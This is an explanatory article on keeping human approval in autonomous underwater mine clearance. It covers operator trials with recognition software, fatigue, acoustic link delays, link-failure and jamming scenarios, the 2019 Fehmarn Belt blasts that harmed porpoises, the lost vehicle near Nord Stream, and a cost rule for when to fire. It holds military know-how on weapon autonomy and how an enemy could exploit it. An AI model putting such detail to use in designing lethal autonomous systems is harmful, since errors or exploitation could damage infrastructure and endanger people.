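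The researchers varied the system's balance of false alarms and missed mines while keeping it right on 83 per cent of images. At one setting, it raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the empty images and missed 22 per cent of the mines. At the other, it raised false alarms on 24 per cent of the empty images and missed 10 per cent of the mines.

After some practice, the participants were right 84 per cent of the time without help. With the system's help, they were right 81 per cent of the time in one setting and 82 per cent in the other. Only the setting with more false alarms made people significantly worse at telling mines from other objects.

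Two judges of about equal skill should do better together than alone. Knocton and colleagues measured skill as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The system's *d′* was 2. If a person with the same skill made independent errors, combining their judgements perfectly would give a *d′* of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, and correct answers on about 92 per cent of these images. The participants gained nothing, although the full gain was not to be expected because the person and the software looked at the same picture and probably struggled with the same objects.

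When the software called more objects mines, people who did not know its false-alarm rate also did so, although the proportion of mines had not changed. A second group, whom the researchers told the rate beforehand, kept a steadier standard and trusted the system more, but was not significantly more accurate. A navy that lowers the software's threshold to miss fewer mines may therefore unintentionally make its operators more willing to approve attacks.

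Knocton and colleagues caution that experienced operators would spot more of the software's errors. But the participants had an easier job than operators at sea. Even at the setting with more false alarms, 45 of the 57 images the software flagged contained a mine. In the earlier example of ten mines among 200 contacts, only 6 of the 82 flagged objects were mines.

An older experiment suggests that a person can add something even when looking at the same picture as the software. In *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*, Barngrover, Althoff and colleagues (2015) used sonar images of dummy mines in San Diego Bay. Volunteers watched pieces of the images flash past at five a second while a headset recorded electrical activity from their scalps. From the recordings, a program calculated how strongly each piece had caught the viewer's attention, without the viewer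 pressing a button.

The volunteers did badly when the pieces were large, because they had only a fifth of a second to search each one. The researchers then used software to cut out small patches around suspicious objects. With these patches, some volunteers improved on the software's results and others made them worse. The best results came from another program, which combined 34 measurements of each patch with the attention scores of five or six people. It beat both the software alone and the best single volunteer.

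That gain required several viewers per picture, the test had only about 75 mines, and the software was much simpler than today's neural networks. At its strictest setting, the software also left out about a tenth of the mines, so the viewers never saw them. In San Diego, a program weighed the viewers' reactions against the software's evidence afterwards, whereas people at Dalhousie saw the software's rectangle and had to weigh it against their own judgement. Recording the operator's opinion before showing the software's may therefore help, though neither experiment tested this.

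### Tired operators and rare mines

Operators often study sonar data after a long day of launching and watching the vehicles that collected it. For *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept trained American military personnel awake for more than 24 hours and analysed results from 36 of them. The participants searched real sonar recordings containing three types of synthetic target. They did one session without help while alert, then three with software that highlighted possible targets, sometimes wrongly.

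Accuracy held steady across the three assisted sessions, but participants' confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. They also trusted the software less, although the software behaved the same way throughout.

This matters for permission because operators' confidence ratings for each detection influence what the navy sends to confirm or neutralise the object. A "probable mine" from an operator who has been awake all night may be correct as often as one from a rested operator, but the confidence rating is less reliable. The experiment doesn't show how much the software helped, because nobody worked without it while tired. Practice may also have offset some of the effects of fatigue.

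Boredom is another problem. Smith and colleagues note that operators commonly go through a whole set of data without finding a threat, and that people tend to stop searching too early when targets are rare. People can also learn to ignore warnings after frequent false alarms, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Obvious mistakes seem to especially damage trust, even if the software is excellent on difficult objects. But in a luggage-screening experiment that Smith and colleagues cite, people found more threats when the software's false alarms looked plainly different from real threats. Obvious errors may therefore both keep people alert and reduce their trust in the software.

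Operators could form the opposite habit at the last check, where someone looks at a camera picture and decides whether a charge should fire. If earlier checks have removed most of the harmless objects, the right answer to nearly every request is yes, and an operator may start approving requests without looking properly. A navy could add pictures of known pipes to the queue during training and count how many the operator approves. None of these experiments tested this last check.

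### When confirmation adds evidence

Suppose the software has already flagged an object. The operator's approval changes the odds that it is a mine as follows:

odds after approval = odds before × *P*(approve | mine) ÷ *P*(approve | harmless)

Both probabilities refer to flagged objects only. An operator who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so the approval adds no information. An operator who sees the same sonar snapshot as the software, with the software's score beside it, might approve 98 per cent of the mines and 90 per cent of the harmless objects. For the 82 flagged objects, the share of approved objects that are mines would then rise only from about 7 to 8 per cent. With a clear camera view, the operator might approve 95 per cent of the mines and 2 per cent of the harmless objects, and the share would reach 79 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why a person's approval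 adds little if the same things mislead both the person and the software.

Another sonar pass at right angles can help a person tell a rock from a mine, because a rock that casts a mine-shaped shadow from one side may not do so from another. It won't help much with an oil drum, but a camera might. Magnetic readings can distinguish steel from rock, but not a steel mine from a steel pipe.

A second specialist who hears "confirmed mine" before seeing the picture is likely to look for reasons to agree, which makes the second judgement less independent. It is better for both specialists to write down their judgements before they compare them.

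Operators' attention is limited, so it should go to the sonar images where it makes the most difference. *On human perception and automatic target recognition* (Williams, Couillard and Dugelay, 2014) used data from a mine-search exercise at sea to compare ways of dividing the work between operators and software, and related the results to how much effort the operators put in. Two later papers used images from exercises off the Belgian coast. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* (2019) used a map of seabed difficulty to divide the images between people and software. *Underwater threat recognition* (2019) also took account of image resolution, which ranged from pixels of 5 centimetres or less to pixels of more than 10 centimetres. Both found that operators were a useful part of the process. This supports dividing the classification of sonar images between people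 and software by difficulty, but it does not show that an attack on an "easy" seabed needs no approval.

### What the operator needs to see

For the steel cylinder in the shipping lane, a useful screen would first show the images without the software's classification. It would include the original sonar image, at least two camera views from different sides, and a scale. It would also show how far the vehicle is from the recorded position, how uncertain both positions are, and whether there are similar objects, cables or vessels nearby.

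The software's score could come next, along with the share of flagged objects on this kind of seabed that have turned out to be mines. Knocton and colleagues suggest that this share may guide operators better than error rates do. It is also more relevant, because an operator facing a flagged object wants to know how often such objects are mines.

The operator should also know where the software performs poorly. Guerneve and colleagues, whose maps estimate detection performance across a survey, also describe a way for operators to categorize the seabed. Software groups similar patches, and an operator looks at typical examples and labels each group, for instance as easy or difficult. In their simulation, seabed type was the main cause of poor recognition, but the simulation left out marine life and acoustic faults. A warning based on seabed type alone could miss poor recognition caused by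 either.

NATO's maritime research centre has worked on related tools, including maps of the remaining risk, a standard message format for different vehicles, and automatic reports that people can read (Pailhas, 2023). A standard format would help an operator judge objects found by another navy's vehicle, provided the messages include the evidence as well as the label.

The operator also has to be able to ask the machine, at a minimum, to move to the other side, come closer, change the lighting, wait for the silt to settle, and send the picture to a specialist. "Not sure" should be an acceptable answer that leaves the charge unfired. If the only buttons are "approve" and "refuse", and refusing means an extra hour's work, the operator will feel pressure to approve.

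### Getting a picture out of the water

Most of these requests need a link that can carry pictures, and radio is almost useless for this underwater. Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave drives currents in it and quickly loses its energy as heat. The wave's strength falls to about 37 per cent over a distance called the skin depth:

δ = 1 ÷ √(π*f*μσ)

Here *f* is the frequency, μ the magnetic permeability of the water and σ its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre. At 1 megahertz, in the AM radio band, the skin depth is about 25 centimetres. A vehicle 40 metres down is 160 skin depths deep, so no usable signal reaches it. At 10 kilohertz the skin depth is about 2.5 metres, so navies can use very low frequencies to send messages to submarines at shallow depth. But the transmitters are enormous, the data rate is far too low for pictures, and a small vehicle couldn't reply the same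 way.

An optical fibre avoids the problem by carrying live video one way and commands the other with no noticeable delay, so the operator can look around the object almost as a pilot would. However, the fibre limits the vehicle's range and can snag on a wreck or break in a strong current. Several vehicles working close together can tangle their fibres.

An acoustic modem sends data as sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater. A question and answer over three kilometres therefore take at least four seconds, but this delay matters much less than the data rate. High frequencies can carry more data, but the water absorbs them over shorter distances, so a designer has to trade data rate against range. In shallow water, echoes from the surface and the seabed arrive late and blur the signal. Ship noise and the vehicle's own movement cause further errors.

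A surface relay combines the two methods, using radio above the water and either sound or a thin cable below. Barracuda's float, for example, uses sound. If the float stays almost overhead, the sound travels only tens of metres, nearly straight up, so a faster modem may work. But the whole link is only as fast as its slowest part. The float can also drift away, get run over or reveal where the vehicle is working.

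The time to send a picture is its size in bits divided by the data rate. A 40-kilobyte image is 320,000 bits. The rates below are illustrative. 5 kilobits per second represents a fairly good acoustic link, and 500 bits per second represents a poor one.

| What the vehicle sends | At 5 kilobits per second | At 500 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50-byte message with mine type, position and score | 0.08 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
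| One 10-kilobyte cropped picture | 16 seconds | 160 seconds |
| One 40-kilobyte image | 64 seconds | 640 seconds |
| 82 images of 40 kilobytes | About 1.5 hours | About 14.6 hours |

These times are for data that all arrives on the first attempt. If a third of the data fails to arrive on each attempt, all the times in the table increase by half.

The short message is 800 times smaller than the image, but it gives the operator nothing to check. A cropped picture is better, but it may cut out a cable lying beside the mine. One solution is to send a small picture of the whole scene first and let the operator choose which part to see in detail.

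A navy would rarely need to send all 82 images by sound, because a survey vehicle can bring its recordings back to the boat, where the crew downloads them in minutes. If a second look then reduces the list to ten objects, the neutralisers have to send only ten images, which takes about 11 minutes on the good link and 1.8 hours on the poor one.

Surfacing to send the picture by radio is sometimes quicker than sending it acoustically from depth. A vehicle that rises at half a metre per second needs 80 seconds to come up from 40 metres and as long to go back down. Radio can send the picture almost at once, so surfacing beats any acoustic link slower than about 2 kilobits per second, leaving aside the operator's thinking time. But the vehicle then has to find the cylinder again, and the approval applies to an object that is no longer in view. The vehicle should compare a new picture with the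 approved one before firing.

### What to do when the link fails

The simplest response is to wait beside the object and keep trying. This suits a brief interruption, such as when a noisy ship passes overhead, but it uses up the battery and needs a time limit.

After that, the vehicle could surface and try radio. Surfacing also lets it correct its position with a satellite fix, but is a poor choice under a busy shipping lane or within sight of an enemy. The vehicle may also drift some way before anyone answers.

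The vehicle could instead mark the object and leave. The mark might be a small acoustic beacon, or just a more accurate position and pictures for the operator to study later. The vehicle can then do other work, though something has to come back and find the object again. This is often the most sensible option for a bottom mine in a closed lane.

Aborting means disarming the charge and going to a recovery point, but an expendable neutraliser may not have enough battery to get there. If it sinks in the lane with its charge aboard, it becomes another explosive object that somebody has to find, so it needs a reliable way to make itself safe and report where it sank.

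The last option is to act on an earlier approval. If the link fails seconds after an operator has studied the picture and approved the attack, firing promptly is easy to defend. Firing is much harder to defend if the operator approved only a sonar contact before launch, because nobody has checked that the vehicle reached the right object.

An enemy might also jam the link. If the vehicle is set to stop when it loses contact, jamming delays the clearance. If it is set to fire, the operator can't prevent it, and an enemy could place decoys beside a pipeline so that the vehicle damages the pipeline. Delay is usually better, since the navy can repeat the mission.

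A lost message can also leave the operator wrong or unsure about what the vehicle will do. Suppose the operator approves the attack and hears nothing back. The vehicle may never have received the order, or it may have received it and be about to fire, with only its acknowledgement lost. Sending more acknowledgements doesn't fully solve this, because the last one can always go missing.

An expiry time on the approval limits the danger. The approval might allow the vehicle to fire until 14:05, after which it must disarm. After that time, plus a margin for clock errors, the operator knows that a properly working vehicle will not fire on that order. A diver would still have to treat the charge as dangerous, because a fault could have prevented the vehicle from disarming.

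### How much the delay matters

Waiting 64 seconds for a picture would add about 2 to 4 per cent to the 30 to 45 minutes that the older tethered vehicles took per contact. On the poor link, the wait of nearly 11 minutes would add between a quarter and a third. That would be a nuisance, but it would rarely delay a lane's opening into the following week.

Over the poor link, sending one image of each of the 200 or so objects cleared at Hormuz would have taken a total of about 36 hours in a four-month operation. On a good link, an image takes one minute to send, but the operator is likely to need several minutes to study it carefully.

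The delay grows when vehicles share a link. Modems that use the same frequencies in the same stretch of water often have to take turns. If ten neutralisers find objects at once, the last picture could arrive nearly two hours later at 500 bits per second. Small vehicles may run out of power before then. Using fibres or separate surface relays, or launching fewer neutralisers at a time, would remove most of the queue.

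Delay matters most when a mother ship has to wait within range of enemy missiles. The commander may then do better to mark the objects, withdraw the ship and come back for them later than to let the vehicles fire without a person's permission. The commander doesn't have that option if other ships have to pass through the lane immediately.

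## What a mistaken detonation and a missed mine cost

How long a navy should wait for a better picture depends on what it could lose by firing at a harmless object or by leaving a mine in place. Two cases from the Baltic show the dangers of clearance, although neither involved an attack on the wrong object.

### What an explosion can damage

The smallest loss from a mistaken detonation is the charge. Kollenberg (2022), in an article on German law, cites an average cost of about €30,000 to clear one piece of old munition at sea. That figure is for a clearance rather than a neutraliser, and a self-guided vehicle that destroys itself could cost much more. If each of the nearly 190 harmless objects cleared from the main lane at Hormuz had used up a $100,000 neutraliser, the waste would have been about $19 million. For a navy with a small stock, the loss of the neutralisers might matter more than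 the money.

The damage is far greater if the object is part of a working cable or a gas pipeline, or a wreck with fuel or human remains inside.

Detonation can do harm even when the object is correctly identified as a mine. The explosion injures nearby animals whether or not the object is a mine, but it injures more of them if it is, because the mine's own explosive may go off too. Blowing up a real mine can also destroy evidence of who laid it. The United States lacked that proof in the *Oil Platforms* case, so a government may badly want to recover a mine intact, or at least photograph it before the charge fires.

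### The Fehmarn Belt, August 2019

The Fehmarn Belt is a strait between Germany and Denmark, with a busy shipping route and a German marine reserve. Between 28 and 31 August 2019, a NATO mine countermeasures group that included German ships blew up 42 British Second World War bottom mines in the reserve. Each mine held 275 to 425 kilograms of explosive, according to *Auswirkungen der Sprengungen von Seeminen im Naturschutzgebiet „Fehmarnbelt“ Ende August 2019* (Wölfing, Liebschner and colleagues, 2020), the official assessment by Germany's Federal Agency for Nature Conservation (BfN).

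All 42 objects were mines. The waterways office in Lübeck had located about 80 munitions contacts in the area in 2016, and 46 of them proved to be British mines of this type. They were also dangerous to move. When a state disposal team tried that year to blast the fuse section off one of them, the whole mine exploded, and the team stopped work on the rest. An expert opinion in March 2017 found that the ageing explosive was becoming more sensitive to knocks.

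German regulators limit construction noise at sea to 160 decibels of sound exposure level, a measure of the energy in a pulse of sound, because louder pulses can damage a porpoise's hearing. Two underwater recorders picked up 18 of the blasts, but 34 of the 36 recordings overloaded, so they give only a minimum level. Many of those minimums were above the limit, including some recorded almost 20 kilometres from the blast. The only two complete readings were below the limit, at 153 decibels from about 15 kilometres and 149 decibels from about 16, so the blasts evidently varied. From the recordings and a sound model, Wölfing and colleagues concluded that nearly every blast exceeded the limit across about two-thirds of the reserve.

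The crews tried to scare animals away for an hour before each blast, and they watched the surface. They saw no marine mammals during the operation, but two underwater detectors recorded porpoise clicks within 15 minutes of at least five blasts.

Siebert, Stürznickel and colleagues (2022), in *Blast injury on harbour porpoises (Phocoena phocoena) from the Baltic Sea*, examined 24 porpoises found dead on the German coast between September and November 2019. Eight had injuries that suggested a blast, including tiny fractures and dislocations of the middle-ear bones and bleeding in the fat that carries sound to the ear. Twelve died of other causes, and for two the cause was unclear. The remaining two had signs of blast injury, but one had been caught in a net and the other hit by something blunt. A porpoise with damaged hearing may be less able to avoid nets and boats.

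The study does not prove that these 42 blasts killed the eight porpoises. Few well-preserved carcasses came from the first weeks after the clearance, though some animals killed in August may have washed up in Denmark. The recorders also picked up what were almost certainly more explosions in November. The carcass count is inconclusive too, with 41 found that autumn, compared with 17 the year before and 55 in 2016. DW reported that the environmental group NABU had accused the navy of killing 18 porpoises, more than the later examinations can support.

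The blasts also damaged the seabed. Thirty-five were on protected reefs and four on protected sandbanks. At the one reef site that scientists had examined by late 2019, the explosion left a crater 5 metres wide and 1.5 metres deep and destroyed the animals and plants for 10 to 30 metres around.

### Which permission the navy sought

The navy consulted the shipping authority before the blasts, according to the German environment ministry's statement *A report by the Federal Agency for Nature Conservation*. It apparently did not consult that agency (BfN), which was the nature conservation authority in these waters.

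German law also required an authority planning to detonate mines at sea to tell the conservation authority and let it comment. The German government confirmed this in *Sprengungen von Munitionsaltlasten und Kampfmitteln in Meeresschutzgebieten*, a reply to members of parliament in November 2019. The members had asked whether the failure to consult broke the law. In its final reply, in October 2020, the government did not dispute the failure, but answered that public safety and conservation have to be weighed against each other in each case, and that the NATO group's presence offered an immediate chance to remove a danger to life.

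The minehunters' convenient visit is a weak argument for skipping the consultation. It may explain the timing, but not why nobody phoned BfN. The authorities had known about the mines for three years and about the unstable explosive for more than two. *Zu naturschutzrechtlichen Rahmenbedingungen für die Beseitigung von Seeminen* (2020), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), notes that urgent notice can be given by telephone. It adds that urgency is usually harder to claim when the mines have long been known, unless someone learns that they are more dangerous than expected. If there is no time to consult beforehand, the authority must do so immediately afterwards. The conservation authority's opinion is not binding, so BfN could not have vetoed the blasts. The research service did not judge this particular case.

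A separate rule forbids killing or injuring porpoises, even unintentionally. The accepted protection during a blast is a bubble curtain, together with effective measures to drive animals away. To make the curtain, hoses on the seabed release compressed air, and the rising bubbles weaken the pressure wave. An authority that blasts without these protections normally needs an exemption, although it may be able to act without one against an immediate danger to life. The navy used no curtain. Its ships could not produce one, and the government said that laying hoses would have endangered the crews because some mines were buried at unknown positions. The government did not mention an exemption in its replies. Prosecutors in Kiel were still investigating in October 2020.

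NATO groups carried out no further clearance blasts of old munitions in German waters up to April 2021, according to the German government's *Beachtung des Artenschutzes bei Sprengungen von Altmunition durch die Bundeswehr*. The navy also ordered acoustic devices called seal scarers. A commission under the Federal Agency for Nature Conservation (BfN) began work on guidelines for such clearances in 2020 and was still drafting them in November 2025, according to the agency's *Altmunition im Meer* (2025).

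Neither a perfect classifier nor a careful operator with a clear picture would have prevented any of the 42 attacks. The missing permission, like Albania's consent in the Corfu Channel, did not depend on whether the objects were mines, and someone had to request it before the first charge went into the water.

### The lost vehicle beside Nord Stream

On 6 November 2015, a routine inspection of the Nord Stream gas pipeline found an armed, expendable mine-disposal vehicle nearby. The University of Plymouth's *Armed mine disposal vehicle found near gas pipeline in the Baltic Sea* (2015), which relays a Radio Sweden report, places it a few kilometres east of the island of Öland. The Swedish military did not consider it a danger to ships or the pipeline, according to World Pipelines' *ROV with explosives seen near Nord Stream pipeline*, though nobody had yet publicly confirmed whose it was.

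The vehicle turned out to be Sweden's own. The fact-checking site Fakenews.pl cites statements by the pipeline company and the Swedish armed forces that the vehicle's control cable was damaged during exercises and its operators lost control of it. The small charge then disarmed automatically, and the Swedish armed forces later removed the vehicle. OE Digital's *Gazprom* reported that in October 2022, after saboteurs had blown up the Nord Stream pipelines, a spokesman for the Russian company Gazprom said the vehicle had belonged to NATO. Sweden did not join NATO until 2024.

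The incident involved a lost neutraliser, not an attack on a pipeline, and no damage was reported. It is a good argument for charges that disarm themselves when the link fails, although a single success is little evidence of how reliably they do so.

The 2022 sabotage of the Nord Stream pipelines gives some idea of the harm a ruptured pipeline can do. *Environmental impact of the explosion of the Nord Stream pipelines* estimates that the four explosions put seals and porpoises within four kilometres at high risk of death and stirred up 250,000 tonnes of contaminated sediment. Those explosions were meant to break the pipes, so a neutraliser with a small charge would probably do much less harm.

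### What a missed mine can do

At worst, a mine left in place can kill people, as in the Corfu Channel. The danger can also last for generations. *Current species protection does not serve its porpoise*, a review of threats to Baltic porpoises, gives an estimate of 175,000 mines laid in the Baltic during the world wars, a large share of which are probably still on the bottom.

Old mines also leak. BfN reports that traces of explosives in Baltic mussels have risen steadily since scientists first detected them in 1999, though not to levels that make normal portions of seafood unsafe. But Maser and Strehse (2020) argue in *Don't Blast* that blowing up munitions where they lie increases the hazard to the environment and to people who eat seafood. BfN would rather bring them ashore when they are safe to move.

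Even a mine that never explodes can be expensive if it keeps shipowners away, and an unexamined pipe can do that just as well.

### A rule for when to fire

A simple calculation shows how these costs affect the decision. Let *p* be the chance that the object is a mine, *k* the cost of the charge, *F* the harm from firing at something that isn't a mine, and *M* the expected harm from leaving a mine in place. *M* already allows for the chance that no ship sets the mine off, so a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million loss gives an *M* of $5 million.

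Firing always costs *k*, and it also costs *F* if the object is not a mine, so the expected cost is *k* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Leaving the object costs *M* if it is a mine, so the expected cost is *pM*. Firing is cheaper when

*k* + (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > (*k* + *F*) ÷ (*M* + *F*).

All values here are illustrative. With *k* = $100,000 and *M* = $5 million, if a wrong shot does no damage, firing is worthwhile when the probability that the object is a mine is above 2 per cent. If a wrong shot does $100 million of damage, the threshold is about 95 per cent.

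In the earlier example of ten mines among 200 contacts, about 7 per cent of the objects the software flagged were mines, as were about 3 per cent of the rest. Both figures are above the 2 per cent threshold for open sand, so if the navy can only fire at an object or leave it, it should fire at all 200.

Usually it can also look again. Suppose a perfect inspection costs *d*, after which the navy fires only at mines. The expected cost is *d* + *pk*, which is lower than the cost of firing at once when

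*d* < (1 − *p*)(*k* + *F*).

At *p* = 7 per cent and *F* = 0, an inspection is worth up to about $93,000. If each inspection costs $20,000, inspecting all 82 flagged objects and destroying the six mines costs about $2.2 million, while firing at all 82 costs $8.2 million. Inspection at that price saves money even where nothing nearby can be damaged, because it uses fewer charges.

Inspecting the object also has to be better than leaving it alone, which it is when *d* < *p*(*M* − *k*). If *p* is 7 per cent, *d* must be below $343,000. This second limit is the one to use beside an expensive pipeline, because firing without inspecting the object is not a sensible option there.

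### Why one confidence threshold can't suit every place

The next table keeps *k* at $100,000 and changes only the place. The values are again invented.

| Place | *M* | *F* | Fire without a further look above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet lane, open sand | $5 million | $0 | 2% |
| Quiet lane, object may be part of a cable | $5 million | $5 million | 51% |
| Quiet lane, object may be part of a gas pipeline | $5 million | $100 million | 95% |
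| Busy tanker lane, open sand | $200 million | $0 | 0.05% |
| Busy tanker lane, object may be part of a gas pipeline | $200 million | $100 million | 33% |
| Closed area that no ship uses | $50,000 | $0 | Never |

A neutraliser with a fixed threshold of 90 per cent would fire too readily at the possible pipeline in the quiet lane and would leave many mines in the tanker lane. In the closed area, a charge isn't worth using even on a contact that is certainly a mine.

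*F* is an average over everything the object might be if it isn't a mine. If one in 50 such objects were a pipeline worth $100 million and the rest were scrap, *F* would be $2 million and the threshold in the quiet lane would be 30 per cent. So a good chart of pipelines and cables can change the right decision as much as better recognition software can.

The formula treats the pipeline as the object under attack. If the pipeline instead lies beside the object, the explosion may break the pipeline even when the object is a mine. This harm, *H*, adds to the cost of every shot, and with *F* = 0 the threshold becomes (*k* + *H*) ÷ *M*. If *H* is $100 million and *M* is $5 million, the threshold is about 20, or 2,000 per cent, so no degree of certainty justifies firing. The navy has to move the mine or leave it. Harm to the porpoises in the Fehmarn Belt also belongs in *H*, if it can be priced.

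### What the rule leaves out

Real inspections are imperfect. The camera operator from the earlier example approves 95 per cent of mines and 2 per cent of harmless objects. In the quiet lane with *F* = 0, that inspection is worth up to about $74,000 instead of $93,000, mostly because the operator dismisses some mines. In the tanker lane, where each missed mine costs $200 million, the inspection has negative value. The navy would do better to fire at every object, or to use the inspection only to learn what it is destroying.

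Time pressure can enter the rule as part of *d*. If a delay costs $50,000 an hour, waiting 64 seconds for a picture costs only about $900, but a two-hour return trip costs $100,000 and is no longer worth it on open sand. A closed lane changes the calculation more. If leaving the object keeps the lane shut at a cost of *C*, whatever the object is, the threshold falls to (*k* + *F* − *C*) ÷ (*M* + *F*). Once *C* exceeds *k* + *F*, it is better to fire than to leave the object, even if it is almost certainly a pipe. This may be why a navy in a hurry would blow up 200 objects to get rid of 11 mines.

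Legal duties don't fit into the formula. The duty to consult BfN applied however dangerous the mines were, and the navy may not treat a coastal state's refusal as a drawback it can choose to accept.

The rule also adds up losses that fall on different people. The navy pays for the charge, a company owns the pipeline, and a tanker's crew may die because of a missed mine. An officer who ruptures a pipeline will face an inquiry within days, but a mine left in the lane may not be discovered for years, and by then it may be impossible to say who missed it. Officers who set their own values for *F* and *M* therefore have a reason to fear firing more than the total harm justifies. A commander can correct for this by setting the values before the mission and signing them.
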